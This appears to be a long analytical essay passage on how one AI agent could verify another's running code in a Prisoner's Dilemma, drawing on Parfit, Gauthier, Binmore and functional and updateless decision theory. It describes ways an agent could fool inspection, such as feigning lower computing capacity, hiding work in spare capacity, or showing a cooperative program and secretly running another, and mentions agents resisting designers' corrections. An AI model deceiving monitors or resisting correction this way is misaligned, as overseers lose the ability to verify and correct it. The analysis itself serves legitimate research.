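An inspector has to answer three questions about a program: whether it is running now, whether it will still be running when it is time to act, and whether anything else is running for the same player. Evidence that answers one question may not answer the others.

Sending someone a file does not show that the file describes the sender. Suppose A claims to be the same AI model as B, and B tests this by asking for the value of a particular weight. A correct answer shows only that A has access to a copy of the model, not that A is that model. B could instead run the claimed program and check whether A behaves as it predicts. But as with all black-box testing, a different program can give the same answers on the inputs B tries.

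B could also examine the machine itself to find out what it is running. B might attach instruments to the processor, copy the contents of its memory and reconstruct the program from the copy. B would then have to trust the instruments, which A may have tampered with, and their connection to the processor. An agent spread across thousands of machines may have no single processor to examine. It could perhaps compress itself onto one machine for the inspection, but it would then have to show that the compressed version behaves like the full one and that it had deleted the full one.

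If A runs a different program that simulates the agreed one and passes on its answers, B cannot detect the change from the answers. But the simulation takes some extra computation, so B might notice that A's replies arrive slightly late. B can do this only by knowing very precisely how fast A's machine is.

Even if B knows exactly what a machine is running, the contents of its memory can be replaced a second later. Whether that happens depends partly on the program's own instructions, which B can read, and partly on who else has access to the machine. A player may therefore be able to prove exactly what it is running today but not that its owner won't intervene tomorrow.

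### Why the third question depends on total computing power

B could audit A to check that A keeps running the agreed program. A would keep detailed logs of the computation, and B could inspect them at any time to see whether they fit both the program and A's observed behaviour. B might not need to read the logs in full. A probabilistically checkable proof lets a checker detect a false claim with high probability by reading only a few randomly chosen places.

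Such an audit can show that the agreed program is running, but not that it is the only program running. Suppose the agreed program needs 30 units of computing power. If A has exactly 30, the program uses all of it. If A has 100, it can run the same program, produce the same logs and use the other 70 for something else. The logs are identical in both cases, so B cannot use them to tell the cases apart. In general, if A's total capacity is M and the agreed program needs m, A has M − m left over. B can learn m from the audit but has to learn M in some other way.

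If B does know M, B can try to use up the remainder. In one informal proposal, B gives A a task that is hard to perform but easy to check, such as inverting a hash function. A hash function turns any input into a short string. Computing the string is quick, but with a good hash function, the only known way to find an input that produces a given string is to try one input after another. B can therefore check an answer almost instantly, while A has to do a predictable amount of work on average to find it. If A has a capacity of 100 and the agreed program needs 30, B would set enough of these puzzles to occupy the other 70. If A delivers the solutions on time while running the agreed program, it has no capacity left for secret work.

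The conclusion depends on the accuracy of B's estimates. If B underestimates A's capacity or overestimates what the assigned work requires, A can use the difference in secret. For example, if A's capacity is really 150, it can do everything B asks and still have 50 units to spare. If A has found a way to run the agreed program with 20 units instead of 30, it has 10 to spare.

B can't remove this uncertainty by testing A. Asking A to work as fast as it can shows only A's minimum capacity, and B needs to know the maximum. A can make itself look weaker during the test by storing its data wastefully, interfering with the fast memory its processors rely on, or running computations and discarding the results. Later it can go back to working efficiently or switch to a better algorithm. The proposal's defenders suggest that both players could use standardised hardware, which would make such tricks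 harder. But B would still have to know that A has no other hardware, so the original uncertainty would remain.

A second objection is that few players would agree to solve the puzzles, because they would have no spare capacity to defend themselves while doing so. Defenders of the idea accept this and limit it to special circumstances. Two players might use it briefly while they negotiate, though the defenders think even this is unlikely. Or a much stronger player might impose it on weaker ones to keep them from plotting, and protect them in return.

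In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player gets 2 more points from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. If giving up the spare capacity would lower A's payoff by more than 2 points, A does better to refuse and accept mutual defection.

Using up spare computation also hinders some secret activities much more than others. A hidden copy of a large AI system might need most of A's capacity, so a full schedule of puzzles would leave no room for it. But a program that takes part of the common stock at a fixed time could be a few lines long and need almost no computation, so B would have to know M almost exactly to rule it out. A could also do its secret planning before the puzzles begin and store the result.

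The alternative to occupying A's machines is to watch all of them. A comment in *canaletto's shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread, describes a world in which an AI system can do nothing in secret because "there is no unsupervised hardware for it to run on". This would deal with small hidden programs as well as large ones, but someone would have to know about every machine and be able to supervise it. Another commenter compares this to a governor with tenants under nearly perfect surveillance. That commenter finds the arrangement plausible for AI systems somewhat more capable than humans, but doubts that several systems far beyond human ability would keep a lasting agreement instead of one taking over by force. Two equal players have no governor, so each would have to open all its machines to the other.

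## Why an agent might go back on the code it showed

Even if B has read A's program and data and knows that A runs nothing else, B still has to predict whether A will keep that program until A acts. That depends on what A has reason to do after B has finished reading.

### The case for replacing the program

An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses the act whose effects are best, taking as fixed whatever the act cannot influence. To value an act a, it goes through the possible states s of everything outside its influence, weights each by its probability, and adds up the payoffs:

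value of a = sum over s of P(s) × payoff(a, s)

The contents of s depend on when the agent chooses. When A picks a program to show, B has not read it yet, so A's choice can still affect what B's program does, which makes the copy-matching program worth showing. Once B has read the program, and if nobody will read again, A can no longer affect B's move, so that move belongs in s.

As in the staged game, a defecting program then gives A a higher payoff whichever move B makes, so it has the higher value whatever probabilities A assigns to those moves. The same rule with the same payoffs therefore leads A to show a cooperative program and then discard it. A's preferences have not changed, but A can no longer influence B's move.

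Derek Parfit gave the best-known example of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other driver nearby is a stranger. The man offers a large reward for a lift home, but he can't pay until he gets there, and he can't lie convincingly. Later writers call the case Parfit's hitchhiker.

Suppose getting home is worth 1,000 to the man, the reward is 100, and the trip costs the stranger 10. Once the man is home, paying would cost him 100 and gain him nothing, so he won't pay if he always does what is best for himself from that point on. The stranger can tell, and drives away without him. A man who would pay ends up with 900, and a man who wouldn't gets 0. The stranger breaks even with only a 10% chance of being paid. Parfit concluded that it can be worse for people to be disposed always to do what is best for themselves, and that they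 then have a self-interested reason to become trustworthy.

### Intending to do something and showing a program that does it

In the desert, the stranger reads the man's face, which reveals what he will do once he gets home. Kavka (1983, *The Toxin Puzzle*) asks whether someone could produce that kind of evidence on purpose. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you intend to drink it. If you do, the money will be in your bank account by ten in the morning, and you are then free not to drink.

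You can't intend to drink while planning to change your mind tomorrow, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. Deciding to drink after all, because a million dollars is worth a day of illness, doesn't work either. By the afternoon, the money will either be in the account or not, and drinking cannot affect it. You know this at midnight, so you expect not to drink and again fail to form the intention. Kavka explains this by treating intentions as dispositions to act that depend on reasons for the act. The million dollars is a reason to have the intention, but not a reason to drink. He compares this to belief, which people can't adopt at will either, because their evidence constrains it. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers, though not all, agree that a rational person couldn't form this intention just by deciding to.

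A program is easier to produce than an intention. Suppose the billionaire paid instead for a robot whose program includes, at midnight, an instruction to pour the toxin into its owner's mouth the next afternoon. The owner could write the instruction at eleven, collect the money in the morning and delete the instruction before lunch. Someone who read only the robot's program would not discover this plan, but a scanner that read the owner's mind would, because the owner can't intend to drink the toxin while planning to delete the instruction.

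A program is therefore weaker evidence of what its owner will do than an intention is. It is equally strong only if the reader also sees whatever will decide whether to replace it. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* assumes that the reader sees this. The post discusses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that you will not take a second box, which contains a small sum. The contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both boxes always gives you more than taking only the closed one. But the commenter points out that an agent who took both would have to execute some instruction in its source code, and the predictor would have read this instruction and left the closed box empty.

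The post's author replies to another version of the argument by describing Rachel, who takes both boxes and doesn't envy people who take one. She would like to have their disposition when the predictor looks, then surprise everyone by taking both boxes. An agent whose entire decision process is in the inspected code can't do this, but a player that merely owns the inspected program can.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

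The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational agent would keep its word in such cases. He contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what best satisfies its own preferences, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people it expects to cooperate too, if this leaves it better off than if nobody cooperated, and doesn't exploit them even when it could. It treats straightforward maximizers as they would treat it. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because it brings the highest utility one can practically attain with others who share it, and once an agent has the disposition, acting on it is rational too.

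To defend the first step, Gauthier argues that when agents can see each other's dispositions, a straightforward maximizer has to expect defection and gets 1, while a constrained maximizer who meets another gets 3. This argument has the same structure as the case for the copy-matching program, with a disposition in place of a text. Gauthier rejects another argument that takes the other agent's action as given, because that action depends on the disposition the other agent sees. The rejected argument favours the straightforward maximizer for the same reason that defecting pays in the ordinary dilemma. Sobel examines both arguments and finds further flaws in the rejected one.

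Gauthier didn't claim that people are fully transparent. He called them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. Suppose a share r of the population are constrained maximizers. Two of them who meet recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise it and loses out with probability q, and otherwise both defect. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average payoffs are:

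- constrained maximizer: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward maximizer: 1 + 4rq

Constrained maximization therefore does better when p/q is greater than (1 + 3r) / (2r). If nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, p must be more than twice q. If half the population are, p must be more than 2.5 times q, and if only a tenth are, it must be more than 6.5 times q.

In this calculation, an agent has the same disposition when it acts as when others judge it. MacIntosh's second step has to justify that assumption.

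### Losing a disposition for just long enough

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but denies that acting on it must then be rational too. In his example, two people who cannot hide their dispositions live on a desert island. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb in order to enslave the other, who makes himself into someone who ignores all threats. This works until the first, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit distinguishes three rules that Gauthier might apply. It is rational to act on a disposition if:

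- when you acquired it, you reasonably believed that it would make your life go better;
- you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better; or
- you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better.

Under the first rule, the man on the island should refuse to hand over the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this but later moved to the second rule, under which a disposition that has failed no longer binds. Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring threats had already saved the man's life. Acquiring the disposition was therefore good for him overall, so under the second rule he should again refuse and die. The third rule avoids this result, but it no longer supports keeping promises. Parfit argues that Gauthier shows, at most, that being trustworthy is in our interests while we are negotiating. If we could break a promise quickly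 and in secret, it would be better for us to lose the disposition "for just long enough to break our promise."

In the staged game, the negotiation ends when B stops reading. A keeps its program under the first two rules. Under the third, A replaces it unless A is also showing its program to somebody else at the time, since Parfit allows that a new negotiation can overlap with an old promise.

Gauthier could answer that a trustworthy agent is unable to drop the disposition. Parfit replies that this wouldn't make acting on it rational, just as being unable to give up the coconut wouldn't make it rational to die. This matters for the theory of rationality, but B only needs to know whether A can drop the disposition in the time available, not whether A's conduct is rational. Parfit also points out that he and Gauthier agree about which dispositions to acquire.

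Parfit also notes that it would be better still to appear trustworthy without being so. Gauthier first answered that people are too translucent to manage this. He later gave up that claim and argued that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the disadvantages of keeping one's promises. Parfit asks what those benefits are for someone who could be insincere without being caught.

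### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore calls this style of argument the transparent disposition fallacy, and he doubts both of the premises it needs. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he traces the idea that people can reliably signal their dispositions from Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank back to Charles Darwin, who considered it at length and rejected it.

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, disputes the assumption that rational agents can bind themselves in advance to act in a particular way, because "to announce a commitment is not to make a commitment." He agrees that people often have good reason to want unbreakable commitments, and that better societies would be possible if they could make them. But commitments need something to enforce them, and a theorist who leaves that out gives the players a power they may not have. Without enforcement, players can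 only reach agreements that enforce themselves, which are equilibria of the game they are actually playing. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection.

The second premise is that others can see the binding. Binmore objects that if people could do this reliably, actors would be out of work and nobody could play poker, and that any newspaper contains accounts of successful deceit. These are everyday observations about human faces, and he doesn't measure how often people misjudge each other. Gauthier's calculation requires only that they judge correctly often enough.

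Binmore also considers what would follow if both premises were true, using two dispositions. A player with the John Wayne disposition always defects, and a player with the Clint Eastwood disposition cooperates only with someone who displays the same disposition. Clint is the same as the copy-matching program, so choosing it never gives a lower payoff than choosing John. Binmore accepts this but says it shows only that Clint is the rational choice in a game whose moves are visible, binding dispositions, not that cooperating is rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the moves are actions.

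Tennenholtz and other program-game theorists can accept Binmore's point because they openly define a new game in which cooperation is an equilibrium. If an agent can secretly replace the code it showed, it is again choosing between actions, as in the original dilemma.

### Danielson's robots

Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) turned the dispute between Gauthier and his critics into a tournament of computer programs, written in the logic programming language Prolog. The programs played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. In Chicken, each player wants to stand firm, but the worst outcome is for both to do so. Players could communicate their principles, test one another's and copy those that worked. The "moral" players, which constrained their own pursuit of gain, did better than the amoral ones, and Danielson sided with Gauthier.

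Danielson's players include conditional cooperators, which cooperate with players that will cooperate with them, and reciprocal cooperators. A reciprocal cooperator also requires that the other player's cooperation depend on its own, so it defects against a player that cooperates with everyone and gets 5 instead of 3. Danielson's chapter on reciprocal cooperation is followed by one titled "A moral monster?" PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues designed two decades later, also defects against unconditional cooperators.

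Danielson's tournament shows that constrained players can do well once others can test their principles. This bears on Binmore's second premise, because a program's text reveals far more than a face does. It answers the premise only partly, since sending a file does not prove that the file describes the sender.

Code also answers part of Binmore's first objection, because a running program needs no willpower. A conditional cooperator that finds a cooperative partner will cooperate even though defecting would give a higher payoff. But the program's owner keeps whatever power it had to withdraw or replace it. In a computer tournament, the organiser collects the entries and runs them, which is the kind of enforcement Binmore asks for. Without an organiser, each owner runs its own program, and the objection applies to the owner in full.

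Copying creates a similar problem even when the players are honest. A player that tests its partner's principle and then adopts it no longer runs the program that its partner tested. This does no harm if the new program cooperates with the partner, but the partner can't tell from the earlier test whether it will. Philipps, writing about how Danielson's method might apply to law, imagines rules of behaviour that split and recombine like strands of chromosomes. Anyone relying on such rules would have to keep checking them for changes.

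### Resolute choice, or removing the option

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended keeping one's word by considering how an agent plans over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines a dynamic choice problem as a series of choices that each seem well suited to a person's concerns but together serve them badly. A player who shows a cooperative program and then replaces it faces such a problem if its partner can foresee the replacement.

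In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen starts from a distinction that the economist Robert Strotz drew in an article largely about people who overvalue near-term consumption. Myopic choosers do whatever looks best at each moment, without asking whether they will later stick to it. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will later want to do and choose only plans they expect to carry out. McClennen adds resolute choosers, who adopt the best overall plan and then fit their later choices to it.

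*Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen, 1993) describes the standard theory as one in which a rule can be no more than a "maxim" for choice, and people who could all benefit from following rules have to settle for a second-best outcome. McClennen wants agents to treat rules as real constraints. In the staged game, two resolute players who each know the other is resolute keep their programs and get 3 each, while two sophisticated players who cannot bind themselves expect the programs to be replaced and get 1 each.

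The standard reply is that a rational agent with foresight removes the option of going back on its commitment. In Kavka's story, your son suggests signing a legal agreement to give all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink the toxin, or hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't. Either arrangement would give you a reason to drink it, so you could intend to, but the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements. Parfit describes a similar device. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. He doesn't need willpower to resist, because he can no longer respond to threats.

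Removing the option to replace a program works only if the other side can see that it is gone and nobody can restore it, and it also prevents the owner from repairing the program. McClennen argues that resolute agents avoid these drawbacks and so do better by their own standards. This shows that being resolute is a good trait, which Parfit could accept, but it doesn't explain why A should keep its program in the gap, when a replacement would bring 5. Parfit raises this question about a deterrent threat that has failed. Gauthier had said that the threatener should carry it out because her policy's expected value depended on her willingness to do so, and Parfit asks, "But why should she remain faithful now?"

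Resoluteness can mean two things. If the agent binds itself by some inner act, Binmore can ask what enforces the commitment. If the agent instead counts its earlier plan as a reason when it chooses again, it needs no enforcement, but it is not following the causal decision rule. A separate question is which decision rules never lead an agent to replace its program.

### What the agent does in the gap

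These views lead to different predictions in a single case. Only A can replace its program, and B knows how A makes decisions. B cooperates only if it expects A's program to stay in place. In one version, A cannot give up its ability to replace the program. In the other, A can give it up visibly and permanently before B reads anything, but loses 1 point by doing so.

| How A decides | What A does in the gap if B relies on it | A's payoff if it cannot remove the option | A's payoff if removal costs 1 |
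|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory, myopic | Replaces its program | 1 | 1 |
| Causal decision theory, sophisticated | Replaces its program, unless it has removed the option | 1 | 2 |
| Trustworthy, but able to drop the disposition at will | Drops the disposition and replaces its program | 1 | 2 |
| Constrained maximizer whose disposition lasts | Keeps its program | 3 | 3 |
| Resolute | Keeps its program | 3 | 3 |

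The third row describes Parfit's agent, assuming that it can foresee its own lapse. Binmore would expect agents only in the first three rows unless something outside A enforces the commitment. Gauthier and McClennen think that a fully rational agent belongs in one of the last two rows. Their view requires A to decide in the same way after the inspection as before it, but does not require B to punish A or read its program again.

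If B doesn't know how A decides, reading A's program may not help. An agent from any row can show the same copy-matching text, so B still has to estimate whether the chance that A will keep it is at least 1/3. To do better, B would have to read the part of A that decides whether to replace the program or, if A's owner decides, judge the owner, as the stranger in the desert judged the driver.

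## Agents that would not choose to rewrite themselves

Gauthier's and McClennen's agents keep their programs because a disposition or resolve persists, and their critics ask what makes it persist. Since about 2009, some decision theorists interested in AI have looked for the answer in the decision rule itself. If A's rule, applied again after the inspection, still ranks the program A showed above every replacement, A needs neither willpower nor enforcement to keep it.

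### Keeping a rule, a plan or a goal

LessWrong's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can modify its own code or design a successor, it would only build an agent that thinks similarly in that regard. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world has a stable goal, because it expects a successor with a different goal to make fewer paperclips. But it might replace its decision rule with one that yields more paperclips. B needs A to be stable in a different way, because A can break its commitment without changing its goals.

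An agent that approves of its own decision rule may still be willing to replace it. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected payoff reaches a fixed level, approves of building another satisficer, so it is what LessWrong calls reflectively consistent. But it may also approve of building a maximizer, which always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, so it is not reflectively stable.

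An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices match the plan it earlier judged best. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of weeks until it arrives. They value $150 in 53 weeks more than $100 in 52 weeks (2.78 against 1.89). After 52 weeks, they value $100 now more than $150 next week (100 against 75). Economists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting, and LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* mentions people who repeatedly snooze their alarms as an example.

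An agent can have either property without the other. If the discounter never looks ahead, it sees no reason to change its rule, so it keeps one that will make it abandon its plans. If an engineer has locked an agent's program, the agent carries out its plans but might change its rule as soon as the lock was removed.

### The causal agent that rewrites itself at eleven

Causal decision theory is not reflectively stable, and Newcomb's problem is the standard demonstration. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor that is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would take only the closed box. Agents who take only the closed box average $990,000, while agents who take both, as causal decision theory recommends, average $11,000.

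Suppose the predictor relies on a brain scan, and the agent can rewrite its decision rule at 11:00. If the scan takes place at noon, the rewrite affects the scan result and therefore what goes into the box, so becoming a one-boxer gains $979,000 on average. If the scan took place at 10:00, the rewrite cannot affect it, and adopting a one-boxing rule would lose $1,000. The causal agent therefore writes itself a rule to take one box if the scan happened after 11:00 and both boxes if it happened earlier. The agent may know that the 10:00 scan allowed the predictor to foresee this rewrite, but it still treats the prediction as fixed because its present choice cannot cause the prediction to be different.

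Decision theorists call the result Son-of-CDT. According to a comment on the essay *Can you control the past*, Son-of-CDT's weakness is that it still neglects correlations that existed before the self-modification.

The same reasoning applies to the staged game, with B's reading of A's program in place of the scan. If A is a causal agent that can rewrite its rule at 11:00 and expects B to inspect the new rule at noon, it will choose a rule that keeps the program it shows. If B already read the program at 10:00, A will choose a rule that discards it. B therefore has to know when A adopted its current rule, as well as what the rule is.

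*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a causal agent that is about to face an exact copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, it leaves its code unchanged and defects, because it now treats the other copy's choice as independent of its own. Its preferences are the same both times, but the second time it calculates the effects of its choices from a point after the copying.

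A causal agent that can rewrite its decision rule at time t will choose to act from then on according to whatever looked best from t. It has no later reason to change the rule again, because the new rule always refers back to t. But a stable rule can still serve the agent badly. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has obtained an agent's original source code and can release a virus that will cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself before the researcher decides, and it would be better off as an agent that refuses to pay. But the researcher's prediction is based on the old code, which the agent can no longer affect, so a causal agent expects refusing to cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. Depending on its beliefs about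 the researcher's model of it, the agent might spend $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses.

### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, which is meant to avoid these rewrites. An agent following it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, counting its effects everywhere that something computes or accurately predicts the function. They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 if both work properly, though neither causes the other's answer. In Newcomb's problem, the agent reasons that the million is probably there if it takes one box and probably missing if it takes both, so it takes one box whether the scan happened at 10:00 or at noon.

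The rule does not treat every correlation this way. In another standard case, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The lesion does not depend on a prediction of the agent's choice, so a functional agent who enjoys smoking will smoke. Causal agents recognise the same difference when offered a binding commitment. They would commit to taking one box before the predictor makes its prediction, but would decline to commit to not smoking.

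Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act" and so never need to pay for a commitment device. Such an agent would pay the driver in Parfit's desert. It would also refuse a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to stop a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage, if the blackmailer starts the program only after predicting that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, and a policy of paying costs $1,000. The functional agent pays if the error rate is above 0.1%.

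Wei Dai had proposed a related theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which imagines a program that knows its own source code, receives an input X and has to choose an output Y. In updateless decision theory, as Dai's proposal came to be called, the agent does not first use X to work out which situation it is in and then choose the best act there. It picks the best complete plan for responding to all possible inputs, then looks up what the plan prescribes for X. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a plan f as:

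EU(f) = sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E)

E ranges over the possible courses of events, M(f, E) is the weight the agent gives E if it follows f, and U(E) is how good E is. The agent can do the whole calculation before it receives any input.

Counterfactual mugging is an example. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth $45 on average. After heads, an updateless agent pays. A causal agent sees only a loss of $10 and refuses, though according to LessWrong it would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss.

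Both theories depend on reasoning about what would follow if a fixed function gave a different output, even though such a function has only one output for each input. Soares and Fallenstein found no fully satisfactory way to formalise this reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares also list the problem as open.

### When agents that can edit their goals leave them alone

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that intelligent systems will try to preserve their goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) identified which kinds of agent the argument applies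 to.

In their model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other selects the policy (a complete rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. The agent can make any change it likes at any time. It values an action by adding up present and future utility, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less:

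value = expected (utility of this step + γ × value of all later steps)

Three types of agent calculate the right-hand side differently:

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to choose later actions | Attitude to rewriting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either its present or its future one | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now | Indifferent |
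| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will actually have by then | Makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a chess program that is rewarded for winning and discovers a bug in its text interface. By submitting a certain command, it can set its own utility to 1, the maximum, in every situation. A hedonistic agent submits the command because its total value then reaches 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. An ignorant agent doesn't connect the edit with its later moves, so it might or might not submit the command, and might equally damage its own circuits. A realistic agent leaves the bug alone because it sees that its future self would stop trying to win after the edit, which is a loss by its present utility function.

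The theorem about realistic agents holds for any environment in the model. If the agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will choose equally good actions, judged by the original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. The proof works one step at a time. Adopting a next policy that did worse after some possible observation would have lower expected value, so an optimal agent would not choose it. The agent may still modify itself in ways that keep its behaviour equally good, such as making itself faster, and its designers do not have to penalise self-modification.

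Many learning systems do not meet these conditions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) names model-free agents, which learn the value of actions without predicting their consequences, and off-policy agents such as Q-learners, which learn about a policy other than the one they follow. The theorem also assumes perfect optimisation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) extends the model to agents that reason imperfectly, whose small errors might accumulate. If each rewrite preserved 99% of an agent's performance, a hundred rewrites would leave about 37% of the original.

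Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's self-modifications cannot affect what it observes. They call this assumption mainly technical, but for B it is the main limitation. A partner who reads the program that will run and responds to it violates the assumption. Even where it holds, a realistic agent can exploit B without modifying itself, because its policy from the beginning may be to show B a cooperative program and run a different one. Neither this policy nor the agent's goal ever changes, so the behavior is consistent with the theorem even though B gets 0.

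### Why a stable agent might need no lock

Functional decision theory gives B more assurance than stable goals do. Suppose that only A can replace its program, and B predicts whether A will do so by working out how A decides. B shows the copy-matching program if it expects A to keep its program, and otherwise shows one that defects.

When A decides what to show, it compares being an agent that shows a cooperative program and keeps it with being one that shows it and then replaces it. If B predicts perfectly, the payoffs are 3 and 1, so A chooses to keep the program. After B has finished reading, A faces the choice again. A causal agent now treats B's move as fixed, but a functional agent still compares what would follow from each output of its decision rule, and B's prediction depends on that output. Keeping the program still gives 3 because B would have predicted this and cooperated, while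 replacing it gives 1 because B would have predicted that and defected. The comparison never changes, so A never has a reason to replace its program and doesn't need a lock, a deposit or a third party.

This also answers Binmore's question about what enforces the commitment. Nothing has to, because A isn't tempted to break it. A can get the payoff of 5 only if B was wrong about A, and A weighs that payoff by how likely such an error is.

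Whether a functional agent A keeps its program depends on how well B predicts A's choice. Let q be the probability that B predicts correctly, whatever A chooses. If A keeps its program, it gets 3 when B is right. When B is wrong, B's program defects, A's copy-matching program defects too because the texts differ, and A gets 1. The expected payoff from keeping is therefore 1 + 2q. If A replaces its program, it gets 1 when B is right and 5 when B is wrong, for an expected payoff of 5 − 4q. Keeping is at least as good when q is at least 2/3, so a functional agent is reliable only towards partners who can predict it that well. If B is only guessing, with q at 1/2, A expects 2 from keeping and 3 from replacing, so it replaces its program.

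Philosophers dispute whether this rule is rational. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz holds that in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, even though people who irrationally take one usually leave with $1 million. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* accepts the rule's recommendations but attributes them to something outside decision theory, such as cooperating with one's past self. B's payoff depends on what A will do, so B doesn't need to settle whether the rule is rational.

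### What B still has to know

Relying on A's stability removes the need for a lock, but it makes B's inspection harder. The program that A shows is no more evidence of stability than it was of trustworthiness, so B has to examine whatever chooses A's programs and be right about it at least two-thirds of the time.

B may not need to know which decision theory A follows. A causal agent that rewrote its rule at 11:00 treats a partner who inspected that rule at noon the same way a functional agent would. A's theory matters if B's knowledge of A is older than the rewrite, for example because B has an early copy of A's code.

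The argument also covers only changes that A chooses. Everitt and colleagues exclude changes that someone else makes to the agent, and a functional agent's owner can retrain it whatever its rule recommends. An owner who reasons causally and can act unseen has the usual reason to swap the program once B has read it. Everitt and colleagues also point out that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' later attempts to correct it. That resistance might reassure B, but it would also prevent repairs that both B and the owner want.

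### Problems in which a stable agent would still rewrite itself

Yudkowsky and Soares say only that functional decision theory is reflectively stable "so far as we know", and only in fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the problem at hand. No decision theory is reflectively stable if a mind reader pays a million dollars to anyone who follows a rival theory. They had no formal criterion for fairness, which is difficult to define. For example, a game that punishes anyone who acts as a functional agent would seems to depend only on behaviour, but functional agents are the only ones bound to lose it.

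*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) proves that, under two assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the paper's sense, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance, and the two may be the same agent at different times. The first assumption is that for every self-modifying action, there is another that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. For instance, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. The paper also assumes fairness, meaning that a plan's payoff depends only on the behaviour it finally produces. For any plan that includes self-modification, another plan therefore produces the same behaviour without it and is worth exactly as much. An agent that chooses the best overall plan thus has no reason to strictly prefer one that includes self-modification.

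The proof takes only a few lines because it relies mostly on the fairness assumption. Tennenholtz's copy-matching program violates that assumption because it responds to A's text, not A's behaviour. If B runs this program and A has written the same rule in a different programming language, A can raise its payoff from 1 to 3 by rewriting itself in B's language. Any agent would want to do this, whatever its decision theory. The rewrite doesn't harm B, because it happens before B reads A's program. Proof-based programs such as FairBot come closer to fairness, since they respond to what they can prove about A's behaviour.

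The theorem also allows an agent to be indifferent between rewriting itself and keeping its current code, and a rewrite that doesn't affect A's payoff could still affect B's.

Dai's original theory, now known as UDT 1.0, needs a further assumption because it optimises one response at a time. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its other press is red, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1, so it may settle for the worse pair. It would then gain by rewriting itself into UDT 1.1, Dai's corrected version, which chooses the whole plan at once. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 is stable if such failures of coordination do not arise, but they find this unsatisfying because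 the agent's trust in itself comes directly from the assumption. They present their results as sketches. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is an unsigned draft meant to extend them to agents that are still learning what follows from their beliefs.

### New information and the race to commit

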